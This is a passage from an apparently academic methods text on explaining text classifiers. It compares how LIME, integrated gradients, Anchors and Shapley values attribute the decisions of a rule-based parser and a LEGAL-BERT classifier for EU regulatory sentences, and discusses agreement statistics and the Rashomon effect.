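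LIME is less dependable when the weights matter. In one review Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative score at one setting of the weights and a positive score at another, and they know of no principled way to choose the setting. The random sampling also adds noise, which is one reason *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against ignoring the uncertainty in LIME's scores. LIME has still helped researchers find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and in one explanation the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

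**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), works on the numbers that enter a network. It starts from an uninformative baseline *x*′, such as a vector of zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each number along the way:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

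*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the scores sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) for a differentiable network. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) states that in practice 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%, and describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

The formula for the example rule is also defined for values between 0 and 1, so the method can run on it. "Shall" gets the integral of 2α² − α³, which is 5/12, and each agent noun gets the integral of α² − α³, which is 1/12. These equal the Shapley values. A real network computes with word vectors, so it may not reproduce them.

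Integrated gradients suits a fine-tuned network, where the researcher would have to compare the method's scores with the rule trace. It cannot explain the parser itself, which looks words up in a dictionary and has no gradient. It also cannot explain the EU classifier, because the output of XGBoost's decision trees changes in jumps and has zero gradient between them.

**Anchors** returns a list of words instead of scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets the required probability of an unchanged label at 95%. The basic search starts from an empty list and adds the most helpful word at each step. Suppose each unlisted word disappears with probability one half. With "shall" and "keep" on the list, at least one agent noun survives in 75% of the altered texts, which is too few. Adding "Operators" raises this to 100%, and the search stops. The list could just as well have contained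 "importers" instead of "Operators".

The original version of Anchors replaces words outside the anchor with similar words of the same part of speech. "Operators" might become "traders", which is also an agent noun. If most replacements are like this, "shall" and "keep" together could pass the 95% threshold, and the anchor would contain no agent.

| Method | "shall" | "keep" | "Operators" | "importers" |
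|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| LIME (long text, equal weights) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients (on the formula) | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Anchors | listed | listed | one of the two agent nouns listed | one of the two agent nouns listed |

Even Shapley values can mislead when compared across sentences. If the sentence named only operators, the rule would need all three of its words, and each would score 1/3. Adding "and importers" cuts the score of "Operators" from 1/3 to 1/12, although the rule has not changed. The agent condition would therefore look weakest in the sentences that name the most agents. Removing all the agent nouns together avoids this problem, because the output then falls from 1 to 0 and the group scores 1 even when scored by deletion.

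### Label or score

The parser returns only a label, while the classifier computes a probability and turns it into a label. Explaining the probability can make the two look different even when they always assign the same label. For example, a classifier could compute its probability by adding 5/12 for "shall", 5/12 for "keep" and 1/12 for each of two agent nouns, and assign the label "regulatory" if the total exceeds 0.9. If one agent noun is missing, the total is 0.92 and the label stays the same. If both are missing, it is 0.83 and the label changes. Without "shall" or "keep", the total is at most 0.58. This classifier therefore gives the same label as the example rule for every combination of the four words. But the deletion scores for "shall", "keep" and the two agent nouns are 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12 when computed from the classifier's probability, and 1, 1, 0 and 0 when computed from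 the rule.

Explaining the label in both systems removes the discrepancy but loses information. If the classifier gives a sentence's label a probability of 99%, removing any one word may leave the label unchanged, in which case every deletion score is zero. Shapley values and LIME are less affected because they also remove many words at once. The label is a reasonable choice for the main comparison, with the probability version reported beside it.

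### Deleting a word can break the parse

The simplified rule checks only which words are present. The real parser needs a grammatical tree, and spaCy has to build a new one for every altered text. If LIME removes "keep", the text becomes "Operators and importers shall records". spaCy may tag "records" as a verb and link it to "shall". The rule then still fires, and "keep" appears not to matter. Removing a comma or a "which" that plays no part in the rule can also change the tree and flip the label, which gives the removed word or comma a high score. Such scores measure how sensitive spaCy is to damaged sentences.

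A researcher could parse the original sentence once, keep the tree, and treat a word as missing only when the program checks its conditions. This explains the rule cleanly, but the classifier would still receive the shortened text, so the two systems would no longer be given the same changes. Replacing words instead of deleting them keeps most sentences grammatical for both. Changing "Operators" to "Containers" tests the agent condition, and changing "shall" to "may" tests the deontic one. The parser accepts any verb, so replacing "keep" with another verb tests none of its conditions, but it could show whether the classifier responds to particular verbs.

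Damaged sentences also limit what we can conclude from a difference in scores. Deletion, Shapley values and LIME use only a system's outputs, so two systems with the same outputs on all the altered texts get the same scores, apart from sampling noise. If the scores differ by more than the noise, the systems respond differently to at least one altered text. But that text may be a fragment such as "and shall records", which would never appear in a statute, so two systems can agree on every real sentence and still get different scores.

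### LIME and Anchors on models with known rules

Sensible explanation methods can highlight different words in the same text. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compared LIME and Anchors on restaurant, Yelp and film reviews. They used classifiers simple enough to read, so they knew which words mattered, and averaged over 100 runs of each method.

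When a classifier checked for a single word, LIME and Anchors both found it, but they gave different explanations when a rule could be met in more than one way. One classifier called a review positive if it contained "good", or if it contained both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest score and gave "not" and "bad" equal, lower scores. Anchors returned only "good", because it is the shortest list of words sufficient for a positive label.

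Repeating a word can remove it from an anchor. For a classifier that required both "very" and "good", the anchor included "very" when a review contained the word four times, but not when it contained the word five times. This happens because the version of Anchors that Lopardo and Garreau describe removes each occurrence independently with probability one half. At least one of four occurrences survives 93.75% of the time, just under the 95% threshold, while at least one of five survives 96.9% of the time, just over it. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, so repetition does not affect it in this way.

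Lopardo and Garreau also used logistic models, in which each word has a known weight. For each review, they compared the words in the anchor with an equal number of the truly most important words, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists. Anchors averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on film reviews. LIME scored higher and ran faster.

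This test favours LIME somewhat, because Anchors looks for a sufficient set of words rather than the words with the largest weights. Sufficiency is arguably more relevant for comparison with a rule trace, since the trace also lists words that were enough to make the rule fire. However, an anchor can differ from the trace even when the rules are identical. If the program stops at the first agent noun and records "Operators", while the anchor contains "importers", the two lists share only two of four distinct words.

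### Measuring explanation agreement

Once both explanations consist of words or word scores, a researcher can use any of four common measures to quantify how well they match. The chance levels in the table are for a 20-word sentence and a random ordering of its words.

| Measure | What it compares | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* overlap | the number of words that two top-*k* lists share, divided by *k* | 0.15 for *k* = 3 |
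| Token F1 | a set of chosen words with the words in the trace | 0.15 for three words in each set |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | the full ranking of words with the words in the trace | about 0.27 for a three-word trace |
| Rank correlation | two full rankings | 0 |

Top-*k* overlap is suited to comparing two lists of word scores. Two random top-3 lists in a sentence of *n* words share 9/*n* words on average, which is 0.45 for 20 words and 1.5 for six. About 40% of random pairs in a 20-word sentence share at least one word. Two shared words are therefore good evidence of a match in a long sentence but weak evidence in a short one. To compare sentences of different lengths, one can subtract the overlap expected by chance and divide by the largest possible gain over chance. Two shared words out of three then score (2 − 0.45)/(3 − 0.45) = 0.61 in the 20-word sentence and 0.33 in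 the six-word one.

Token F1 suits comparison with a trace. If the trace has three words and the classifier's five highest-scoring words include two of them, precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/3. F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 2/(3 + 5) = 0.5. F1 depends on how many words the researcher counts as chosen. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids that decision by using the whole ranking. Researchers commonly calculate it by averaging the precision at each trace word's position. If the trace words rank first, second and fifth, this gives (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87.

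Rank correlation uses the most information but can mislead here. Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, compares the positions of all the words, and most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the rule. Suppose the example rule applies to a 20-word sentence, so that 16 words tie at zero. If the classifier ranks the four relevant words perfectly but gives the other 16 slightly different scores, as a real network will, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.70. A modest correlation may therefore reflect only noise among irrelevant words.

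Random lists are also too easy a standard for the EU data, because every sentence contains "shall" or "must". If both systems always rank that word in their top three, they share at least one word in every sentence, and choosing the other two at random raises the average to 1.21. Their overlap would look well above chance even if they never agreed on the verb or the actor. It is better to score the deontic word separately and calculate agreement on the rest. Articles and prepositions also inflate the apparent agreement, because neither system is likely to rank them highly. Drawing the random lists only from nouns and verbs would reduce this effect.

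### Word pieces, negation and missing words

LEGAL-BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, so integrated gradients would produce several scores for a word like "recyclables". Adding these scores gives one score for the word and keeps the total across the text equal to the change in output. Methods that delete whole words avoid the problem. spaCy may still split a text differently from the explainer, for instance at a hyphen, but a researcher can match the two by character position. When a word such as "shall" appears more than once in a sentence, LIME gives all its occurrences a single score, while the rule trace identifies a particular one.

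Single-word scores can mislead when a sentence contains negation. The Anchors paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the example "This movie is not bad". LIME gives "not" a positive influence there, so a reader might expect "not" to have a positive influence in "not good" too, which it doesn't. The anchor lists "not" and "bad" together. In the EU rules, "shall not" meets the deontic condition just as "shall" does, so "not" should score zero for the parser, but a classifier might give it a high score in a prohibition. Treating "shall not" as one unit makes the comparison fairer, and keeping the signs of the scores prevents a word that counts against a label from matching one that counts for it.

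Missing words are harder to handle. LIME's copies contain only words from the original text, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, and Lundberg and Lee require absent features to score zero. When the parser rejects "It shall apply from 23 November 2016" for lack of an agent, deleting words cannot supply one. Unless a deletion breaks the parse, the parser outputs 0 for every copy and every word scores zero. The classifier may have given "apply" a strongly negative score, but the parser's scores provide nothing to compare it with. To test the parser's reason, the researcher has to add an agent, for example by changing "It" to "Operators", and record whether each system's label changes.

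### A protocol for the comparison

The comparison should start from a random sample of test sentences, including those that either system got wrong, which the EU study's sample excluded. At that study's rate of disagreement, a sample of 300 should contain around 60 sentences on which the two systems disagree. Anyone who needs more can draw extra disagreements and weight the results to correct for oversampling them.

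Before running anything, the researcher should write down the unit of text, what replaces a removed word, the explainer and its settings, and the measure of agreement. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Both systems' scores should be for the same label, "regulatory", even where one system classified the text as "non-regulatory". Otherwise "shall" could get a positive score from both systems for opposite conclusions, and this would count as agreement.

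The parser's trace shows which words met its conditions, so we can check LIME against it. If LIME's top words for the parser do not match the trace, LIME is a poor guide to the classifier on that kind of sentence. A good match is encouraging but does not guarantee that LIME also works on the classifier, so experiments with planted rules test that separately. Repeating LIME on the same system with new random samples shows how much agreement is possible. If two LIME runs on the classifier share only 2.4 of their top three words on average, an overlap of 2.2 between parser and classifier is close to the maximum.

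The classifier's explanation needs a check that does not rely on sentence fragments. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose measuring sufficiency. If a property explains one prediction, other texts with that property should get the same label. Suppose LIME highlights "shall", "keep" and "Operators" in a sentence that the classifier labels regulatory. The researcher can collect other real sentences containing those words and count how many the classifier also labels regulatory. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that the result depends on the texts used, so a figure from tax law may not hold for environmental law.

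Finally, the researcher should score the overlap separately for cases where the parser and the network assign the same label and cases where they don't. Suppose the overlap is 0.6 when the labels match and 0.1 when they differ. The pooled average is then 0.50 if 80% of the labels match and 0.575 if 95% match, even though the overlap within each group is the same.

The clearest evidence comes from sentences that both systems label regulatory. Both labels depend on words that are present in the sentence, so an overlap near chance would mean that the systems reached the same label through different words. When both label a sentence non-regulatory, the parser's deletion scores are mostly zero, so replacing or inserting words is more informative than calculating an overlap.

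If only the parser labels a sentence "regulatory", its trace lists the words that should have counted. The classifier's scores can show whether those words had little influence or were outweighed by others, such as "following". If only the classifier labels the sentence "regulatory", the parser's trace usually lists no words, so the useful information is which words influenced the classifier. In "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties", a high score for "inform" and none for "It" would suggest that the classifier relies on the verb. Replacing "It" with "The data exchange" would test this, because a classifier that had learned to check for an actor should then change its label.

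## What low agreement between two accurate classifiers implies

The EU parser and classifier label 80% and 84% of the test sentences correctly, but they disagree on about one sentence in five. Brandsma and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier learned something other than the parser's rules. To judge that interpretation, we need to know how often two systems this accurate would disagree anyway, and how much explanations differ between models when no hand-written rule is involved.

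### How accuracy limits agreement

With only two possible labels, two systems disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates, and let *w* be the share of sentences that both get wrong. The first system is then the only one to err on *e*₁ − *w* of the sentences, and the second on *e*₂ − *w*, so

disagreement = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*w*.

The parser's error rate is 0.20 and the classifier's is 0.16, so they agree on a fraction 0.64 + 2*w* of the sentences, where *w* is the fraction both get wrong. If they never err on the same sentence, *w* is 0 and agreement is 0.64. If the parser errs wherever the classifier does, *w* is 0.16 and agreement is 0.96. If their errors are independent, *w* is 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032 and agreement is 0.704.

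The range of possible agreement narrows as systems become more accurate. Two systems that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of texts, whatever rules they follow. High agreement between very accurate systems is therefore almost no evidence that their rules match.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ that chance would produce:

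α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pooled labels of both systems differ. If a share *p* of the pool is "regulatory", *D*ₑ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), apart from a small correction that doesn't matter with 1,451 sentences. When the two labels are equally common, *D*ₑ is 0.5. An alpha of 0.58 then means that the systems disagree on 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 of the sentences and agree on 0.79. From the formula above, *w* is (0.79 − 0.64)/2 = 0.075.

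The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a perfect chooser, an imaginary program that always picks whichever system is right. It fails only when both are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − *w*.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong (*w*) | Agreement | Alpha, balanced labels | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Independent errors | 0.032 | 0.704 | 0.41 | 0.968 |
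| Implied by an alpha of 0.58 | 0.075 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.925 |
| Largest possible | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The parser and the classifier agree more than two unrelated systems of the same accuracy would. They make the same error more than twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Brandsma and colleagues call 0.58 relatively low because Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.800, or 0.667 where tentative conclusions are acceptable. Those limits come from content analysis, where researchers use them to decide whether labels are reliable enough to use as data. They are poorly suited to judging whether two imperfect classifiers follow the same rule. Even the classifier's agreement with the human labels it learned from is 0.66, just below the lower limit.

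Alpha also depends on how common each label is. If only 10% of the pooled labels were "regulatory", *D*ₑ would be 0.18, and two systems that agreed on 90% of sentences would have an alpha of 0.44. That is lower than the EU figure, although the raw agreement is higher. Alphas from different collections of texts are therefore hard to compare.

### The EU figures with the real class balance

The labels in the EU test set are not quite balanced. The published precision and recall imply that 41% or 49% of the sentences are regulatory, depending on which system's figures we use. "Regulatory" then makes up about 38% or 43% of the two systems' pooled labels, and *D*ₑ is 0.47 or 0.49. With these values, an alpha of 0.58 means agreement of about 0.80, *w* of about 0.08 and accuracy of about 0.92 for a perfect chooser, which are close to the results we got by assuming balanced labels.

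The two systems share more errors than the difficulty of regulatory sentences alone would explain. The parser misses 30% of these sentences and the classifier 21%, while their error rates on non-regulatory sentences are 11% and 14%. If errors were independent within each class, both systems would be wrong on just under 4% of sentences, half the observed share, and alpha would be about 0.39. The highest alpha these error rates allow is about 0.88, so the observed 0.58 is somewhat less than halfway between the value under independence and the maximum.

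The excess of shared errors could arise even if the systems share no rule. Some sentences may be hard for any method, for example because they are long or scanning garbled them. Mistakes in the human labels would also add shared errors, because when an annotator mislabels a sentence and both systems label it correctly, the test counts an error for each system. If this happened in 4% of sentences, it would explain the whole excess. Only one person judged each sentence, so nobody knows how often it happened.

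### What combining the systems could gain

According to the paper, high accuracy with only moderate agreement leaves room for a combined system to do better. The test results support this as a claim about the highest accuracy a combined system could reach. The two systems disagree on about 290 of the 1,451 test sentences. The classifier is right on roughly 175 of these and the parser on roughly 115. Always trusting the classifier gives 84% accuracy, while picking the right system every time would give about 92%. To improve on the classifier, a combined system has to pick the right one in more than 60% of the disagreements.

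Brandsma and colleagues propose using the parser's label whenever the parser finds an actor, and the classifier's label otherwise. The parser labels nearly all sentences with an actor regulatory, so the combined system would label a sentence regulatory whenever the parser or the classifier does. This changes about 105 of the classifier's labels, all from non-regulatory to regulatory.

Some of those changes would correct the classifier's errors, and the others would introduce the parser's false alarms. The parser raises between 80 and 95 false alarms on the test set. If the classifier avoids all of them, most of the 105 changes are wrong and accuracy falls by four to six percentage points. If the classifier already makes the same false alarms, every change is a correction and accuracy rises by about seven points. If the two systems' errors are equally correlated in both classes, the gain is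 between zero and about one point. The published table is not detailed enough to determine which case is closest, but the results file from Nature of EU Rules would be.

A better combination might take into account why the parser found no actor. If the subject is a pronoun or a word missing from ConceptNet, the parser's rejection is weak evidence and the classifier should decide. If the subject is in ConceptNet but not classed as an agent, the rejection is more credible. This could recover "The ISSB shall monitor and review" without accepting every sentence about a process, though it would need testing on new sentences.

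Combining the systems is also useful without a good way to choose between their answers. They are right about 90% of the time when they agree (0.72/0.80), but even the better system is right only 60% of the time when they disagree. An office with time to check a fifth of its sentences by hand would do well to check the ones on which the systems disagree.

### The same rule with low agreement, different rules with high agreement

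None of this shows which rules the systems follow. Suppose two programs apply the same hand-written conditions to trees from different grammatical parsers. Wrong trees flip the label on 20% of sentences in one program and, independently, on 16% in the other. The programs then agree on 70.4% of sentences, which is less than the EU systems do, even though their conditions are identical.

One program in the earlier pair checks only for an agent noun, and the other checks only for an action verb. If 97% of sentences have both cues or neither, the programs' agreement is 0.97, and with balanced labels alpha is 0.94. Anyone who used alpha to judge how similar the rules are would conclude that these two programs are far more alike than the other pair, even though they have no condition in common.

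Disagreements are still useful for finding sentences to study, but distinguishing a different rule from a noisy version of the same one requires reading those sentences, not just counting them.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Models' explanations can differ even when there is no reason to expect the models to follow different rules, so differing explanations alone don't show that two classifiers follow different rules. Machine-learning researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose performance on a task is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With a relative tolerance ε, a model belongs to the set if its error is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest error.

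Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 20 neural networks on AG News, a collection of short news texts sorted by topic. The networks had the same design and received the same texts in the same order; only the random starting values of their weights differed. They averaged 91% accuracy, with a standard deviation of one point. Their predicted probabilities were nearly identical, with an average distance between two networks of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

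The team then explained the networks' predictions on up to 300 held-out texts with five methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For each pair of networks, they used only texts that both labelled the same way, and compared the 11 highest-scoring words. With most methods and measures, the differences between networks were large and varied widely from pair to pair. Müller and colleagues conclude that an explanation of one model cannot stand in for an explanation of another, however similar their accuracy. They do not report how much two random lists of words would overlap, so it is clearer that the explanations vary than how much they have in common.

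A larger experiment is closer to the EU case because it used a pretrained language model. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. They did this 100 times on the same 8,000 Belgian press articles, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the training texts. They then examined ten short excerpts that 26 journalism students had all classified the same way.

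All 100 models gave the same label to eight of the ten excerpts, and 96 agreed on another. The models split 43 to 57 on the last one, although every student had called it opinion. So even a text's label can depend on the order of the training data.

Bogaert and colleagues explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the words. The method uses no random sampling, so it always gives the same scores for the same model and text. Any difference between two models' scores for a text must come from their training. For each text, the team correlated every model's word scores with the average scores of the other models. The mean correlation levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news excerpts and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion excerpts, once they included enough words.

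These figures overstate how well two individual models match, because averaging over 99 models removes most of the random variation from one side of the comparison. If all pairs of models correlate about equally, at *r*, one model's correlation with the average of many others is about √*r*. Squaring the figures would then give a correlation between two individual models of roughly 0.36 to 0.64 on news and 0.16 to 0.25 on opinion.

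Keeping only the highest-scoring word from each explanation made the correlations even lower. This matters for the top-three lists in the EU study because short lists leave out the many moderately important words on which models may agree.

People's explanations vary too. Bogaert and colleagues asked the students and 16 other readers to highlight the words behind their own decisions. The readers agreed more than the models did on the most important words. They were also more consistent on opinion texts, whereas the models were less consistent on them. Overall, the team found that the models' explanations were not systematically more variable than people's. Similarly, two lawyers might agree that a sentence states a duty but underline different words.

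When an office checks a classifier's reasons against the old rules, the result applies only to the network it checked. A network retrained on the same data may have the same accuracy and give nearly all the same labels, but its word scores may match the rules better or worse. The office would therefore have to repeat the check after each retraining.

### Traditional models against neural networks

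The parser and the EU classifier differ in more than their random seeds, so it helps to know how much explanations vary between kinds of trained model. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared four kinds of text classifier. Two were traditional models with a separate feature for each word. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was XGBoost, applied here directly to words rather than to a language model's vectors. The other two were neural networks, BERT and an LSTM with attention. An LSTM reads the words in order, and attention gives each word a weight in the result.

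The models were 88.8% to 95.5% accurate on 12,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. For each review, the team listed the ten most important words according to each model's internal measure. To compare two models, the team divided the number of words their lists shared by the number of distinct words in the two lists. The last column below converts this ratio into shared words out of ten.

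| Pair of models | Overlap | Shared words out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the SVM | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| SVM and XGBoost | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 0.14 | 2.5 |

All of these models learned from the same human labels, and none contained a hand-written rule. A parser that shared three of ten words with a BERT classifier would match it about as well as a linear model trained on the same data does. The two neural networks did not match each other well either.

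Part of the difference comes from the models' internal measures of word importance, which are not comparable. The SVM's measure is the size of a word's weight, XGBoost's is the reduction in training error from splitting on the word, and BERT's is an average of attention weights. When Lai and colleagues ran LIME, which uses only a model's outputs, on both the SVM and the LSTM, the two models' word lists overlapped more than they had under the internal measures on all three datasets.

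Lai and colleagues expected two models' explanations to be more similar when the models gave the same label. This was generally true for sentences from film reviews, but not for the other tasks. The SVM and the LSTM sometimes shared fewer important words when they agreed on the label than when they disagreed. This happened with LIME on the Yelp reviews, and with every method on a set of genuine and fake hotel reviews. Two models can therefore agree on a label while relying on different words. They can also use the same words but weigh them differently enough to reach opposite conclusions.

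Longer texts usually produced lower overlap. A long sentence contains more words that could support a label, and accidental matches are rarer. In the EU data, this would affect non-regulatory sentences more, since some of them are very long. Lower overlap for that class could reflect length alone, so the classes should be compared on sentences of similar length.

### Whether different explanations mean different behaviour

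If two equally accurate models receive different explanations, either the models respond to different features or the explainer has exaggerated a small difference. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart. Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as expected.

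Suppose an explainer names feature A as most important for one model and feature B for another. If the explanations reflect the models' behaviour, the first model should respond more strongly than the second to a change in A, and less strongly to a change in B. The team tested this on two sets of numerical data, California house prices and wine quality ratings. They trained 85 models on each and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest, 16 for housing and 27 for wine.

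SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons. LIME did so in 3% of comparisons on the housing data and almost never on the wine data. On the housing data, 76% of these differences under SHAP and 72% under LIME had no matching difference in the models' sensitivity. On the wine data, the figure for SHAP was 66%. Spieker and colleagues note that this is close to what randomly assigned importance scores would give, and suggest that many differences between explanations come from the explainer.

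When the explainer ranked the same feature first for both models, changing that feature moved both predictions in the same direction in 86% to 99% of cases. So matching explanations were a better guide to the models' behaviour than differing ones.

Applying this to text calls for caution. The datasets have only 8 and 11 numerical features, and a few of these may dominate every good model. All 16 housing models used gradient boosting. The test changes one feature at a time by a fixed amount, whereas SHAP values also include a feature's effect in combination with others, so a real difference between models could fail the test. Spieker and colleagues also leave open whether LIME's results are nearly identical because the models depend on the same feature or because LIME's simple local model smooths away their differences.

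The same check works for a parser and a classifier. Suppose that in "Operators shall keep records", LIME ranks "Operators" highest for the parser and "keep" highest for the classifier. Replacing "Operators" with "Containers" should then affect the parser more, and replacing "keep" with an unusual verb should affect the classifier more. If neither happens, the difference between the two explanations is not good evidence that the parser and classifier follow different rules.

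### Different explainers on one model

Explanations can differ even for a single model. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets of film reviews and sentence pairs. They explained its predictions on 500 texts from each dataset with five attribution methods and a score based on attention. For each pair of methods, they calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same words. A tau of 1 means the rankings put every pair of words in the same order, and a tau of 0 means they do so for half the pairs, as random rankings would on average.

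Most of the average tau values were below 0.3. LIME and integrated gradients had a tau of 0.29 on short film-review sentences and 0.11 on longer reviews. If there were no ties, the two methods ordered about 64% and 55% of word pairs the same way. LIME and another method, DeepLIFT, had a tau of 0.003 on a set of question pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Only two pairs of methods agreed much more closely, with averages from 0.39 to 0.60. One pair is integrated gradients and a version of SHAP based on it, and the other is DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP based on it. Agreement between two explainers can therefore reflect a shared calculation, and it does not show that either is faithful. A researcher who wants to check LIME's scores against another method should choose one that works differently.

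Like Spearman's coefficient, tau can be low because of noise among unimportant words. But Krishna and colleagues, whom Neely and colleagues cite, also compared explainers' top-ranked features and found considerable disagreement on text, images and numerical tables.

Neely and colleagues found substantially higher agreement between explainers on a simpler network, a bidirectional LSTM. Disagreement also varied across the 20 news classifiers that Müller and colleagues tested, even though these shared a single design. For each classifier, they ranked pairs of explainers by how much they disagreed. The rankings were correlated but not the same, with an average tau of 0.67 when the researchers compared the top 11 words. A researcher therefore cannot assume that two explainers will disagree as much on one network as they do on another.

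Some of the variation comes from running LIME and Kernel SHAP with too few random samples. Müller and colleagues increased the number of samples until stability stopped improving much. For LIME, 19 of the 20 news classifiers reached this point at 100 samples or fewer, but the other needed 300. The default for LIME in Captum, a widely used software library, was 50. The right number has to be found by testing the classifier at hand, and a comparison of two systems should use enough samples for the less stable one.

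### Frozen and fine-tuned language models

LEGAL-BERT stayed frozen in the EU study, whereas Bogaert and colleagues and Neely and colleagues fine-tuned their language models, and Müller and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. A figure for the variation between fine-tuned networks may therefore be wrong for the EU classifier.

Retrained classifiers may vary less when the language model is frozen, because every version receives the same vector for a sentence and training can change only how XGBoost uses it. Fine-tuning can also change the vectors. However, a LEGAL-BERT vector has hundreds of entries, many of which carry overlapping information. Two XGBoost classifiers can split on different entries and still reach the same accuracy, and deleting a word may affect those entries differently.

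The choice may also affect which words influence the classifier's predictions, because fine-tuning could strengthen either the information about the subject or a shortcut such as the phrase "replaced by the following".

To test whether two kinds of classifier rely on different words, a researcher needs several of each kind, trained on the same labels, so that mixed pairs can be compared with pairs of the same kind. Suppose a researcher trains ten classifiers with a frozen LEGAL-BERT and ten with a fine-tuned one, then uses LIME to explain their predictions on the same sentences. On average, two frozen classifiers share 2.4 of their top three words, and two fine-tuned ones share 1.8. If a mixed pair also shares about 1.8, the fine-tuned classifiers vary more, but the mixed pairs show no further difference. If a mixed pair shares only 1.0, the two kinds rely on different words in a way that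 random variation does not explain.

A useful first step would be to compare the influential words of the study's own classifiers. XGBoost was about equally accurate on top of the frozen BERT, LEGAL-BERT and InLegalBERT, so the three classifiers form a small Rashomon set. The published comparison applies LIME across many sentences to only one of them. If the other two have quite different influential words, the list of 25 words for regulatory sentences describes one of several equally good classifiers, not what classifiers generally learn from the labelled data.

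### A baseline for the parser and the classifier

A low overlap between the parser's reasons and the classifier's is informative only if it is lower than the overlap between equally good classifiers. To measure that baseline, the researcher has to train several versions of the classifier. Changing the random seed is enough to make the versions differ if the classifier is a fine-tuned network. It may not be enough if the classifier is XGBoost trained on the output of a frozen language model, because XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling and can return the same trees each time. In that case, the researcher can draw a new random sample of the training sentences for each version or change the language model.

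The researcher can then treat the parser as one more model in the group and calculate, for each model, the average overlap between its explanations and those of all the others. If the parser were no different from the *m* classifiers, it would have the lowest average with a probability of 1/(*m* + 1). That is one in ten with nine classifiers and one in 20 with 19, so the usual 5% standard of evidence requires at least 19. Training that many XGBoost models on stored vectors takes little computation, but explaining all of them with LIME takes a lot.

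The same correlation can mean different things depending on the baseline. Suppose the parser's word scores correlate at 0.45, on average, with those of a single classifier. If the classifiers behave like CamemBERT on opinion texts, each correlates with the group's average explanation at only about 0.45. The parser then matches a single classifier as well as the average explanation does, and most of the apparent disagreement is variation between classifiers. If they behave like CamemBERT on news, each correlates with the average explanation at about 0.70. Dividing 0.45 by 0.70 gives an estimate of 0.64 for the parser's correlation with the average explanation, so a real difference remains.

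Label agreement also needs to be measured between retrained classifiers. If two retrained classifiers agree on 95% of the test sentences, the parser's 80% agreement with the classifier reflects a real difference between the systems. If they agree on only 84%, retraining alone produces most of the disagreement. The EU study doesn't provide this figure because it reports only one classifier for each language model.

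As a second baseline, the researcher can repeat the comparison with another explainer that works on both systems, such as Kernel SHAP, and check whether the parser still differs clearly from the classifiers. The scores will probably change, but that conclusion should hold. If the parser differs clearly under LIME but not under SHAP, the result depends on the explainer, and only changes to the sentences themselves can show which result is right.

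If both methods separate the parser from the classifiers, the difference is more than random variation. It may still come from the human labels. To check, the researcher could train another group of classifiers on the parser's labels. If their explanations are much closer to the parser's, the labels account for much of the difference. If they are just as far away, either the networks reproduce the parser's labels without using its rule, or the explainer cannot recover the rule from a network.

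## Experiments with rules planted in the training data

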